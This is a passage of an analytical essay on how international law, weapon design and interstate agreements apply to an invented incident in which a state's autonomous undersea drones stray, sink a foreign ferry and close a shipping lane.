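Schmitt and Wood disagree with Crootof less than it seems. They show that careless people can't escape responsibility by blaming a machine, whereas Crootof is mainly worried about harm that occurs even when nobody was reckless. Their argument does not remove that harm, and Wood's reasoning implies that a launch that was reasonable at the time breaks no rule, however badly it ends. Wood could fairly add that this problem is not new. A bomb with a faulty fin can kill civilians without anyone being at fault, and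 no court convicted anyone over Iran Air flight 655.

Autonomous weapons widen the old gap in two ways. First, a flaw shared by many weapons can turn a single blameless error into hundreds of attacks, whereas a faulty bomb usually does the damage of one bomb. Second, fault is spread across more people. The failings behind the loss of the British Tornado in 2003, for example, ranged from software criteria to training and missing equipment, and it is hard to see any of them as a crime. A dozen people may each have been slightly negligent without being reckless, and the criminal law of war provides little basis for prosecuting them.

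State A's lawyers would therefore have a weak case in arguing that a malfunction is not an attack. They could also argue that there was no armed conflict, but that would help them with the first strike at most. They would have a stronger case that nobody committed a crime. Their strongest case would be over the closure of the shipping lane, provided that the drones do not legally count as mines. State A could then have taken every precaution the law requires for an attack, and still have kept forty tankers in port for a day and brought two nuclear powers closer to war, without breaking a clear rule of the law of armed conflict.

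## State responsibility when a weapon fails outside an armed conflict

If no armed conflict existed when the ferry sank, State B's lawyers would rely on the UN Charter and the rules on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out in 2001. Under those rules, a state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Attribution is the easier element to establish. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, notes that the conduct of a state's armed forces, including deploying an AI system, is attributable to the state even when they exceed their authority. State A therefore could not avoid attribution by arguing that the software chose the ferry.

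The obligation that State A breached is harder to identify. Article 2(4) of the Charter forbids states to use force against one another, and the main exception is self-defence against an armed attack. Neither the Charter nor the Commission's articles specify how careful a state must be in determining that it is under attack, whether it relies on people or a machine.

### Three accidents under the sea

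Legal scholars have used three hypothetical accidents to compare possible standards of care. All three involve a navy's armed undersea drones, which stay at sea indefinitely and fire missiles at anything they identify as attacking their country.

In one scenario, two foreign warships are exercising their right of innocent passage, which lets ships cross another state's coastal waters peacefully. Drones misread this as an imminent attack and sink both ships. The drones' owner had put them through its standard tests, including some in realistic conditions.

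Under strict liability, the state that owns the drones is responsible no matter how careful it was. Under a standard of good faith and objective reasonableness, it may not be responsible if it honestly believed the drones would use only lawful force and a reasonable state could have believed the same. The owner would have to prove this. A reasonable owner would also withdraw the remaining drones and retest them.

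Some scholars propose a stricter standard for AI, which they call "abundance of caution". It would also require the owner to have very high confidence in the drones' performance, hire friendly hackers to attack them, and test them against an opposing AI system. The owner would probably fail this standard, because such testing should have revealed the fault.

The proposal does not define "very high". For example, to be 95% confident that the drones make fewer than one such error in 100,000 encounters, a navy would need about 300,000 realistic trials without a mistake. A navy that took the standard literally might be unable to deploy its drones.

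In another scenario, a hostile state poisons the data used to train the drones. The drones mistake a neighbouring country's cruise ship, with 1,000 passengers, for a warship about to attack, and fire on it and on a naval operations centre ashore. If the poisoning happened before the legal review and testing, the state that owns the drones is probably responsible, assuming that reasonable security would have prevented the poisoning and reasonable tests would have exposed it. That state has a better defence if a hacker got past good security and altered the drones after testing.

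The saboteur may also be responsible. Tampering with another state's software is not normally a use of force, but the argument that the saboteur caused an unlawful use of force against the neighbour is stronger if it could foresee that the drones might fire missiles. The neighbour has to decide whether to strike the owner, so the owner would need to contact the neighbour immediately and might have to open the drones' records to the neighbour's investigators.

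The last accident begins without a recognition error, when one navy's drones meet another's just outside the first navy's coastal waters and approach to study them with sonar. The second navy's drones jam the sonar, as they were trained to do. The first navy's drones treat jamming as hostile and fire warning shots. The second navy's drones treat any shot in their direction as an attack and sink all of the first navy's drones.

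The US Navy's legal handbook does not count warning shots as a use of force. But jamming is not very threatening, and the first navy could have programmed its drones to give a milder warning. The second navy's drones were in international waters and under fire, though no human life was at risk. Neither navy had tested its drones against another country's. That might have been excusable in 2015, when undersea drones from different countries rarely met, but many navies now operate them. The better view is that both navies acted unreasonably.

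State A would have trouble even starting a defence of this kind. Its drones had orders to hit any patrol boat that entered a defined area of sea, and entering an area is not in itself an armed attack. State A would have to show that it reasonably expected an imminent attack from boats in that area, and explain why its drones were outside it.

### How governments have treated mistakes

After the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 in 1988, the United States suggested that a state might not be legally responsible if it mistakenly believed it was under attack. Argentina, Brazil, Britain, France, Italy, Japan and West Germany seemed to agree. But Iran maintained in its 1990 submission to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) that the attack was deliberate, and that even a mistake would have involved "gross negligence and recklessness" and been no less unlawful.

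The ICJ never decided the case because Iran and the United States settled it in 1996. The United States paid $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability. Papp (2016) found that the ICJ had never ruled on the merits of any case about an attack on another state's aircraft.

The American plea also fits a ship's captain better than a machine. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic has tentatively accepted an excuse for honest and reasonable mistakes, but only for on-the-spot reactions to what looks like an overwhelming and immediate danger. The captain of the *Vincennes* had a few minutes, but the people who designed, tested and programmed State A's drones presumably had months, so the speed of the drones' attack does not excuse their mistakes.

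The ferry sinking closely resembles an incident in October 1904, when a Russian fleet crossing the North Sea on its way to fight Japan mistook British trawlers near the Dogger Bank for Japanese torpedo boats and opened fire. Britain came close to war with Russia. An international commission later found the firing unjustifiable, and Russia paid compensation. RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021) argues that the commission applied absolute liability, because it did not find the Russian commander negligent. The commission's report is weak support for that conclusion, because it came from an inquiry into facts held four decades before the UN Charter banned the use of force.

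Self-defence is not the only way out for State A. It could also argue that an accident isn't a use of force in the first place. Most of the specialists whom Buchan surveys think that Article 2(4) requires some kind of intent, but they mean different things by it. On the narrowest view, a state must hit the particular target it meant to hit. A middle view, which Buchan finds the most common, requires only that it meant to use force against the state it hit. The broadest view requires only that it meant to use force against somebody. Buchan himself thinks no intent is necessary. The choice matters a great deal:

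| Incident | Meant to hit that target | Meant to hit that state | Meant to use force | No intent required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A's drones sink State B's ferry | No breach | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| State A's drones sink a third country's ferry | No breach | No breach | Breach | Breach |
| A missile launches itself and kills people abroad | No breach | No breach | No breach | Breach |

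State A avoids responsibility only on the narrowest view, because its officers did send the drones to attack State B's boats. The owner of the third country's ferry would have a weaker claim than State B, even though the third country had no part in the dispute.

Buchan's best evidence for his view is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia. The embassy had moved in 1996, but the CIA reviewed its map in 1997 and 1998 without adding the new address. China called the bombing a violation of international law "whether deliberate or not". But it did not say that the United States had breached the ban on force, and other lawyers treat that omission as evidence for the opposite view.

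Just Security's *Drones Over Europe* examines a more recent case, in which a Russian drone hit an apartment building in Galați, eastern Romania, on 29 May 2026 and injured two people. Romania's president suggested that Ukrainian air defences had knocked the drone off course. The incident was at least the 28th Russian drone incursion into Romania since the invasion of Ukraine, yet no government accused Russia of using force against Romania. The article concludes that the law is unclear on whether a use of force must be intentional, though it leans towards requiring intent.

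Russian jamming has sent Ukrainian drones into Latvia, where one exploded at an oil storage site in May. If a use of force requires no intent, as Buchan argues, Ukraine may have used force against a friendly country because of something Russia did. Buchan would answer that a state must have caused the harm, and he treats foreseeability as part of that test. But Ukraine knows by now that jamming diverts its drones, so the foreseeability requirement may not relieve it of responsibility.

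What governments say after an accident is weak evidence for either side. Romania and Latvia had political reasons to avoid accusing anyone of using force, and China had reasons to sound severe. The disagreement matters less for State A than it would for Ukraine, because State A meant to threaten the country it hit.

### Why force majeure rarely helps

A state that has breached an obligation can still plead force majeure, which excuses the breach if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, made it materially impossible to comply. State A might argue that jamming was such an event. Albader (2023), in *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*, examines how each element of the plea applies to autonomous weapons.

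Force majeure is a poor fit for State A. Under the Commission's articles, as reproduced on the online legal database Trans-Lex, a state cannot use the plea if its own conduct helped to bring the situation about or if it had assumed the risk. State A chose the drones' software and their fail-deadly setting, and it could hardly claim that jamming was unforeseeable. Even if State B did the jamming, State A's choices contributed to the result, although State B's part might reduce the compensation State A owes.

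The plea also tends to weaken as states gain experience with interference. The first navy to lose a drone to a new kind of interference might honestly call it unforeseen, but a navy could not say so after nine others had lost drones the same way. States that deploy autonomous weapons because the weapons can operate through jamming have in effect said that they expect jamming.

The owner of the poisoned drones has a better case, provided the attack came after testing and defeated good security. Some lawyers would still reject the plea, arguing that anyone who sends armed AI to sea should expect people to tamper with it. Even if the plea succeeds, the state may have to pay for the material losses it caused, because the Commission left that question open.

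If State A has no excuse, it owes full reparation, which covers damage that can be valued in money, including lost profits. State A could therefore have to pay for losses to the owners of delayed tankers as well as for the ferry, if its breach caused those losses.

### May the victim shoot back?

Compensation will not remove the immediate danger in the strait, so State B's leaders will also ask whether they may use force. They may do so in self-defence only against an "armed attack", a term the ICJ reserves for the gravest uses of force. According to Martin in *On Iranian Gunboats*, the United States takes the minority position that any unlawful use of force is an armed attack. An American government in State B's place would therefore claim a right to self-defence at a lower threshold than most governments would.

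The leading case on mines is *Oil Platforms* (ICJ 2003). In October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, an American-flagged Kuwaiti tanker, and injured six of its crew. Three days later, American forces attacked Iranian oil platforms. They attacked more platforms in April 1988, after a mine damaged the frigate *Samuel B. Roberts*.

The United States had to prove that Iran was behind both incidents, and the court was not satisfied that it had. The satellite pictures of the missile site were unclear, and a witness had given his statement ten years after the events. The judges called the Iranian serial numbers on mines near the frigate "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", because Iraq had been laying mines too.

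The judges also said that a missile fired from more than 100 kilometres away could not have been aimed at the *Sea Isle City* in particular, but was "simply programmed to hit some target in Kuwaiti waters". They found no proof that whoever laid the mine that struck the *Bridgeton*, another American-flagged tanker, had meant to harm that ship or other American vessels. They concluded that these incidents, even taken together, did not amount to an armed attack on the United States.

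The phrase about the missile is a fair description of an autonomous weapon. If an armed attack must be aimed at a particular state, a country whose ship is struck by a weapon programmed to hit any suitable target may have no right to reply with force. That would be perverse, because a less discriminating weapon would give its owner a better defence. Just Security notes that some lawyers reject the court's emphasis on aim, and the critique *The Oil Platforms Case* concludes that the judges dealt inadequately with the law of self-defence. The court's emphasis on aim is less of a problem for State B, because State A's drones were looking for State B's boats. The judges also accepted that mining a single warship might be enough to justify self-defence, but they did not discuss whether the same applies to a passenger ferry.

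State B would still have to show that its response was necessary and proportionate. The ICJ called the test of necessity "strict and objective", and refused to allow the United States any discretion in applying it. It doubted that destroying the platforms was necessary, partly because Washington had complained to Tehran repeatedly about mines but never about military activity on the platforms. It also thought the whole American operation in April 1988, which destroyed two Iranian frigates, disproportionate to a mine strike that had killed nobody. (Iran still won no compensation, because the court found no breach of the trade treaty under which it had sued.)

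On that reasoning, State B's strongest case is for destroying the 23 drones still at sea. They could strike again, State A cannot call them back, and destroying them would kill nobody. Bombing the naval base would be much harder to justify if the sinking was an accident, because it would not stop drones that the base can no longer control.

State B's leaders might bomb the base anyway because they honestly but mistakenly believe more attacks are coming. They would then need the same excuse as State A. The standard in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations, is what they could reasonably have known at the time, which is more forgiving than the court's language. Under that standard, two nuclear powers could exchange fire without either having broken the ban on force, provided State A's testing of its drones and State B's misreading of the sinking were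 both reasonable.

State B can also take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to get State A to end its breach or make reparation for it. For example, State B might suspend a trade agreement. Countermeasures may not involve force, and they are lawful only if State A committed a breach, so State B would bear the risk of having misread the law.

### The duty to warn ships

The law on the use of force is less useful to the owners of the forty tankers. Buchan thinks that merely sending armed forces or an AI system into another state's waters isn't a use of force, and neither is economic harm alone. A few states disagree about economic harm, at least when a cyber operation causes it. A closed shipping lane with no casualties therefore probably falls outside Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, but two ICJ cases about mines show that other rules apply.

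In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, and 45 sailors died. The International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid the mines. IILJ's *Summary of Relevant Aspects of Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (2016) records that the court nonetheless held Albania responsible, by 11 votes to five, because Albania must have known about the mines and had warned nobody.

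In its *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949), the ICJ would not assume that a state knows everything that happens in its waters. But it let Britain rely on indirect evidence, since a victim can't easily investigate inside another country. The court found that laying the mines would have taken at least two hours, and that the nearest mine lay only 500 metres from a coast that Albania watched closely. To test what a lookout could see, the court's experts sailed a blacked-out boat past a monastery on a moonless night, and observers ashore could see and hear it. On the day of the explosions, Albanian lookouts reported the British ships almost two hours before the first one hit a mine, which was long enough to warn them.

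The court based the duty to warn on general principles, including freedom of navigation and "elementary considerations of humanity, even more exacting in peace than in war". It did not rely on Hague VIII, the mine treaty, which applies only in wartime. This reasoning helps State B considerably, because the duty does not obviously depend on whether a drone counts as a mine or whether an armed conflict exists.

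Albania's duty concerned its own waters, but State A's drones might be outside State A's waters. The ICJ's judgment in *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and Against Nicaragua* (1986) helps to address that situation. An American agency had arranged the mining of Nicaraguan ports in early 1984, and the United States had warned no one. The court held that a state breaches humanitarian principles if it lays mines without warning in any waters that another state's ships have a right to use. By 12 votes to three, it also found that the mining breached the duties not to use force and not to interrupt peaceful maritime commerce.

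The United States mined those ports on purpose, so the finding about commerce may not extend to an accident. The duty to warn is easier to apply. State A may not have known at once that its drones had strayed, but it knew that they had not responded to the recall signal, and captains could see them in the lane. State A had at least a day to broadcast a warning before the ferry sailed, while Albania had two hours.

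If State A had announced that thirty armed drones were missing, it would have met its duty to warn, but the tankers would still have stayed in port and the lane would have stayed closed. The duty to warn therefore protects lives better than it protects trade. State A would owe more for the ferry than for the tankers, because the tankers' captains had already seen the danger.

State B also could not lawfully clear the lane without State A's consent if the drones had drifted into State A's territorial waters. Three weeks after the Corfu explosions, British ships swept the channel without Albania's consent and found the minefield that helped prove Britain's case. The court unanimously held that the sweep had violated Albanian sovereignty.

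### The victim chooses

No court would rule on a state's responsibility for the failure while the crisis lasted. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states accept its jurisdiction. In Corfu Channel, it held Albania responsible almost two and a half years after the mine explosions. It later ordered Albania to pay Britain £843,947, and the two countries did not settle the debt until the 1990s.

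In the meantime, State B's government would have to interpret the law for itself. Baker thinks that maritime law is unlikely to deter or remedy the misuse of uncrewed vessels consistently. It also does not reliably determine how a government will respond to an accident. Romania treated the Galați strike as a by-product of another country's war, while the United States responded to the mining of the *Samuel B. Roberts* with force. State A therefore could not predict from the law whether State B would use force.

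State B's lawyers could give its leaders a strong argument for demanding compensation, a good one for sinking the stray drones and a weak one for bombing the base. The leaders would probably have to choose a response before anyone had recovered a drone and found out why it fired.

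## Measures to prevent and contain these failures

State A's drones had two safeguards, a boundary and a 48-hour limit. The boundary failed because the drones lacked an accurate position, and the time limit was too long to protect the ferry. Engineers could build stronger safeguards, but most would either give an enemy a way to disarm the drones or make the drones less useful in combat.

### Limits built into the weapon

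| Design measure | Likely effect in the invented incident | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire when position is doubtful | Ferry survives, lane stays closed | Jamming disarms the fleet |
| Arm three drones at a time | Three hits at most, not seven | Four boats can get past |
| Permission to attack that expires | Ferry survives, lane stays closed | Long jamming disarms the fleet |
| Surface with a light on, or sink, at a set time | Lane reopens sooner | Navy exposes or loses its drones |
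| Different software in each group | Fewer hits | Several programs to build and test |

A boundary works only if the weapon can find its own position. State A could have added an inertial system, which estimates position from the drone's own movements and needs no outside signal. Its estimates get worse over time, but they only need to be accurate enough to show that the satellite position is wrong by several kilometres. The drone could then hold fire.

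Capping the number of attacks is harder once a fleet has lost contact, because no drone has a record of the others' attacks. State A could use clocks to arm its thirty drones in ten groups, each for a different tenth of the 48 hours, so that only three drones could attack at any moment. Three hits might still sink a ferry, though, and State B could get a boat through by sending four at once.

A recall needs a working communications link, as Horowitz and Scharre note in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). A navy can get round this by making its drones hold fire unless they regularly receive permission to continue. If State A's drones had needed fresh permission every six hours, they would have held fire long before the ferry sailed, because they had been out of contact for about a day. But an enemy could disarm such drones by jamming them for six hours. A longer interval would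 make that harder but would leave stray drones armed for longer.

Any command link also gives hackers a way in. A forged recall could send the drones home just before an invasion, and a forged target list could direct them to attack anyone. Encryption makes forgery difficult. State A could also limit the damage from a forged message by designing the drones to accept only two messages, one extending permission and one ending it, but it could then no longer redirect them after launch. Governments also worry about their own suppliers, and the White House memorandum of June 2026 tells agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American forces depend on.

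Governments have already agreed reliability figures for self-neutralisation in one type of weapon, anti-personnel landmines scattered by aircraft or artillery. Under a 1996 protocol, no more than one in ten may fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. If State A's drones met only the one-in-ten standard, an average of three of the thirty would still be live at the deadline. If they met the one-in-a-thousand standard, there would be about a 3% chance that any were live, assuming independent failures. A software fault could stop all the timers at once, but the protocol's back-up is much simpler, a part such as a battery that runs out.

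Captains must also be able to tell that a drone is neutralised. It could surface and show a light, but the light would also help an enemy find and capture it, and captains would have to trust State A's account of what the light meant. The drone could sink itself instead, but the navy would then lose it.

Varying the software across a fleet limits how many weapons a single flaw can affect. The space shuttle had four main computers running the same software and a fifth running software from a different contractor, in case one bug stopped the other four. Suppose the navy divided the fleet of 1,000 weapons, whose shared flaw had a 0.1% chance of appearing, among three independently written programs, each with its own 0.1% chance of a flaw. The fleet would still average one wrongful attack per deployment, and the chance of some failure would triple to about 0.3%. But nearly every failure would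 involve only a third of the fleet, and the chance of all three programs failing together would be one in a billion.

The real chance would be higher. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on 27 programs that students had written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Recognition programs trained on similar pictures of patrol boats would probably share weaknesses too. Using three programs also makes testing harder, because with a fixed budget each gets only a third of the trials.

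### What national policies require

The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons makes some of these limits compulsory. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commanders intended, or else stop or get further input from an operator. That rule would not have stopped State A's drones, because they could not detect that they had left their area.

Time limits raise another difficulty because targets move. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm against a particular formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and the directive does not make clear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one.

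Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Reviewers must check, among other things, that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A substantial change to its software, targets or surroundings can require a new review. Supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks are exempt, but a fleet designed to keep attacking without contact with its operators would not qualify.

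The review takes time, so the deputy defense secretary can waive it "in cases of urgent military need". Officials are therefore most likely to waive it in a crisis, when a mistake could do the most damage. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit waivers and make reviews transparent, and noted that the directive does not cover the CIA. According to the trade publication Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision clarified the process without adding major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

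The directive requires the military to reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than to the lowest possible level, and sets no figure for what is acceptable. It also does little about closed shipping lanes, because only a use of force counts as an unintended engagement, and drones could keep tankers in port without firing.

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the review process into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would require ways to intervene or terminate, records of how each weapon selects targets, and a central register of failures and near misses. Such a register might have drawn attention to the Patriot's mistakes in training before 2003. The draft would also give more work to the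 Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department had proposed cutting by two-thirds.

Suppliers can limit how their technology is used, but the Pentagon has resisted such limits. In early 2026 it took coercive measures against Anthropic after the company refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wants suppliers to accept "any lawful use", according to the Arms Control Association.

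China has not published a comparable directive, but it explained its position in papers to the UN talks in Geneva in 2018 and 2022. It favours banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it describes as lethal, free of human involvement throughout their operation, impossible to terminate, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features, the ban would cover few real weapons. State A's drones had a recall command and a timer, so they would probably fall outside the ban even though the recall failed. The American directive covers many more weapons but bans none outright.

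### Rules of the road between rivals

A state cannot learn from a rival's national rules how to interpret a drone in the wrong place, but an agreement between the two might help. The nearest model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after their warships had harassed each other for years. In May 1967, for example, the American destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan.

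Under the agreement, ships watching the other navy had to stay out of its way. Crews could not aim guns or missile launchers at passing ships, or shine lights at their bridges, and they used agreed signals to explain their movements. The two governments normally warned mariners three to five days before any activity at sea that might endanger ships or aircraft. After a collision, naval attachés exchanged information, and officers from both navies met every year to discuss what had gone wrong. The agreement did not limit the size of either navy or set a minimum distance between ships.

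The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement worked reasonably well, though historians cannot know how many clashes it prevented. CNAS calls it a perceived success, and Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks it reduced the risk of accidental conflict "albeit mildly". It did not resolve underlying disputes, and in February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea because the two governments disagreed about the right to sail through Soviet coastal waters.

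Horowitz and Scharre have outlined an equivalent for autonomous systems. It could include rules of behaviour, notice of deployments in disputed areas, regular meetings between officers, and a hotline. They offered it as an idea to examine rather than a finished proposal.

Drones complicate each part of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Its rules relied on captains who could judge what counted as getting in the way and ask the other ship what it was doing. A drone needs that judgement in its software, and one that has lost contact can't answer a nearby ship's questions or ask its own officers for help. At the annual meeting, a Soviet officer could explain why a captain had turned, but a navy might have to reveal a drone's code to explain the same manoeuvre.

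On the other hand, a rival can watch how a drone behaves without seeing its code. CNAS describes a "shoot-second" rule, under which autonomous systems never fire unless someone fires on them first. If both sides followed it, neither side's drones would start a fight, and State A's drones would have ignored the ferry as long as they recognised that it had not fired. But a navy that follows the rule lets its enemy shoot first, which is a serious disadvantage for a small drone that one hit can destroy. Early attempts to regulate submarines failed for a similar reason. The old rules on stopping merchant ships required submarines to surface, which exposed them to attack, and navies abandoned those rules in the First World War.

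Advance notice of deployment areas would help State B recognise stray drones. If State A had announced its fifteen-kilometre box, State B could have seen that drones in the shipping lane were outside it. State B's patrol boats could also have used the notice to avoid the box. That might suit State A if it only wanted to protect its base, but not if it was planning an ambush.

A hotline would have been most useful before the ferry sailed. Suppose there was a 60% chance that State A would call if it had lost control of its drones, and only a 10% chance if it was planning an attack. A call would have cut State B's later estimate that the sinking was deliberate from 83% to about 45%, while an apology would have cut it only to 82%. But if State A did not use the hotline, perhaps because its officers were embarrassed or still looking for the drones, the estimate would rise to about 92%.

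A crisis call also helps only if the other side answers. After an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Markings are less promising. A navy could use paint, lights or radio broadcasts to show how autonomous a vessel is, but it would have reasons to lie, and many weapons can switch modes after leaving port. Even operators have sometimes misunderstood their own systems, and Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal people trust but misunderstand could be more dangerous than no signal.

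Governments could also declare some areas off limits to autonomous weapons. Shipping lanes would be a natural choice because they are already marked on charts. But rivals tend to disagree most about the waters where accidents are most dangerous, and a government may fear that keeping its drones out of those waters will weaken its claim to them. A ban also would not stop a drone from straying into a lane by mistake.

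The record of similar agreements in Asia is mixed. The United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but incidents continued. China and India clashed on their Himalayan border in 2020 despite several agreements, but both sides generally avoided using firearms, which probably kept the death toll down. That year, Senior Colonel Zhou Bo of the Chinese army argued for measures with the United States that would cover military AI, citing the 1972 agreement as an example.

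Horowitz expects an autonomous incidents agreement to work best in peacetime. He also cautions that sharing information about safety may help a rival build more reliable weapons. State B might want State A's drones to recognise ferries correctly, but not if the same improvement made them better at sinking patrol boats.

### The Political Declaration and the Geneva talks

Agreements among many states could set common standards for testing and control. The most widely accepted is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and sixty countries have endorsed. These countries promise, among other things, to test their systems and to be able to disengage or deactivate them if they behave in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections, and neither China nor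 Russia had endorsed it by the end of 2024. An early version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version governments endorsed in November 2023 left this out.

Many governments want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose protocols restrict landmines, blinding lasers and other weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. At their review conference in Geneva in November 2026, they asked a group of government experts to write an instrument on autonomous weapons during 2027 and 2028. According to the legal news site Jurist, the states will decide whether the instrument will be binding only after it is drafted.

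Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots titled its announcement *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though Jurist describes the same 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that the existing law of armed conflict already covers these weapons, and raised procedural objections.

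Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that most states had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two in the morning, the text had become an offer to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. Ninety minutes later, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions. Løvold favours a treaty and calls the result a non-committal process. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward", and it does commit the experts to producing a text.

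It is too early to say what that text will contain, but little suggests it will cover escalation or sea lanes. The proposals Løvold describes would mainly clarify or codify the law of armed conflict, which protects civilians but mostly does not cover either issue. In 2023 the same expert group agreed that states should, where necessary, limit the targets, duration, area and scale of an autonomous weapon's operations. Such limits would also make shipping lanes safer, though the group agreed to them for a different purpose.

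Governments have also raised stability at the UN General Assembly, which voted 152 to four in December 2023 for a resolution that expressed concern about arms races and a lower threshold for conflict. The Assembly could also host treaty talks that no single state could block. Governments took a similar route with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which they negotiated outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons after it had produced weaker rules. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. If they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would not cover three of the nuclear powers whose drones are most likely to meet in a disputed strait.

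### What a rival could check

Rules about a weapon's visible behavior are the easiest to verify. State B could use satellites and patrol aircraft to see whether State A's drones stayed in an announced area, left on time or fired first. Checking whether State A had used three different recognition programs, or whether a person had to approve each attack, would require access to software that navies keep secret. States may not answer even general questions about their weapons. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on its reviews of any particular weapon.

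A demonstration could help with some features. State A might invite foreign officers to watch a drone lose contact, disarm itself and surface. They would learn that one drone could do this on that day, but not whether the rest of the fleet had the same settings.

Cryptography offers another partial solution. In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states keep records of each attack and secure them with digital fingerprints, short codes that change if anyone alters the record. State A could go further by giving fingerprints of its drones' software and orders to a neutral body before launch. After the sinking, it could show investigators the originals, and they could check that nobody had rewritten them, but they would still not know whether the drones had run that software.

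State B might be able to answer that question by recovering one of the strays, as Ukrainian investigators did when they read the code on the drone that crashed in Zaporizhzhia. If the software matched the fingerprint and the orders covered only the box near the base, State A would have far better evidence of an accident than an apology. But the work could take days, and State B's engineers would learn a lot about the 22 drones still at sea.
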